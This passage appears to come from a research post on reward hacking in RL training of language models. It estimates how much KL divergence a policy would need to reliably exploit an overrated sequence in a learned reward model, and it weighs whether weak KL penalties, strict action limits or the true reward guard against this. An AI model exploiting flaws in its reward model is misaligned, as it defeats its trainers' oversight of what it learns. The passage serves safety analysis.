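A KL penalty can block some of these plans. Judging by Kwa and colleagues' figures, a policy would need a KL divergence of about 1,300 to always produce the overrated sequence they found. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy would lose 13 points to gain about 2. With the weight of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, it would lose only 0.13. Reward scales differ between models, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a weak penalty may protect a policy mainly because ordinary training is unlikely to find such a sequence, and a planner might find it. A very strict limit on the agent's actions would be safer, but Jenner points out that an agent confined to a few approved plans would not be very useful.

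Jenner also mentions using the true reward directly, which would leave no fitted model for the agent to exploit. That would require far more human judgement or much more efficient learning. Jenner's best guess was that the problem is serious and needs a deliberate solution, but that solving it is no harder than obtaining a sound reward signal.
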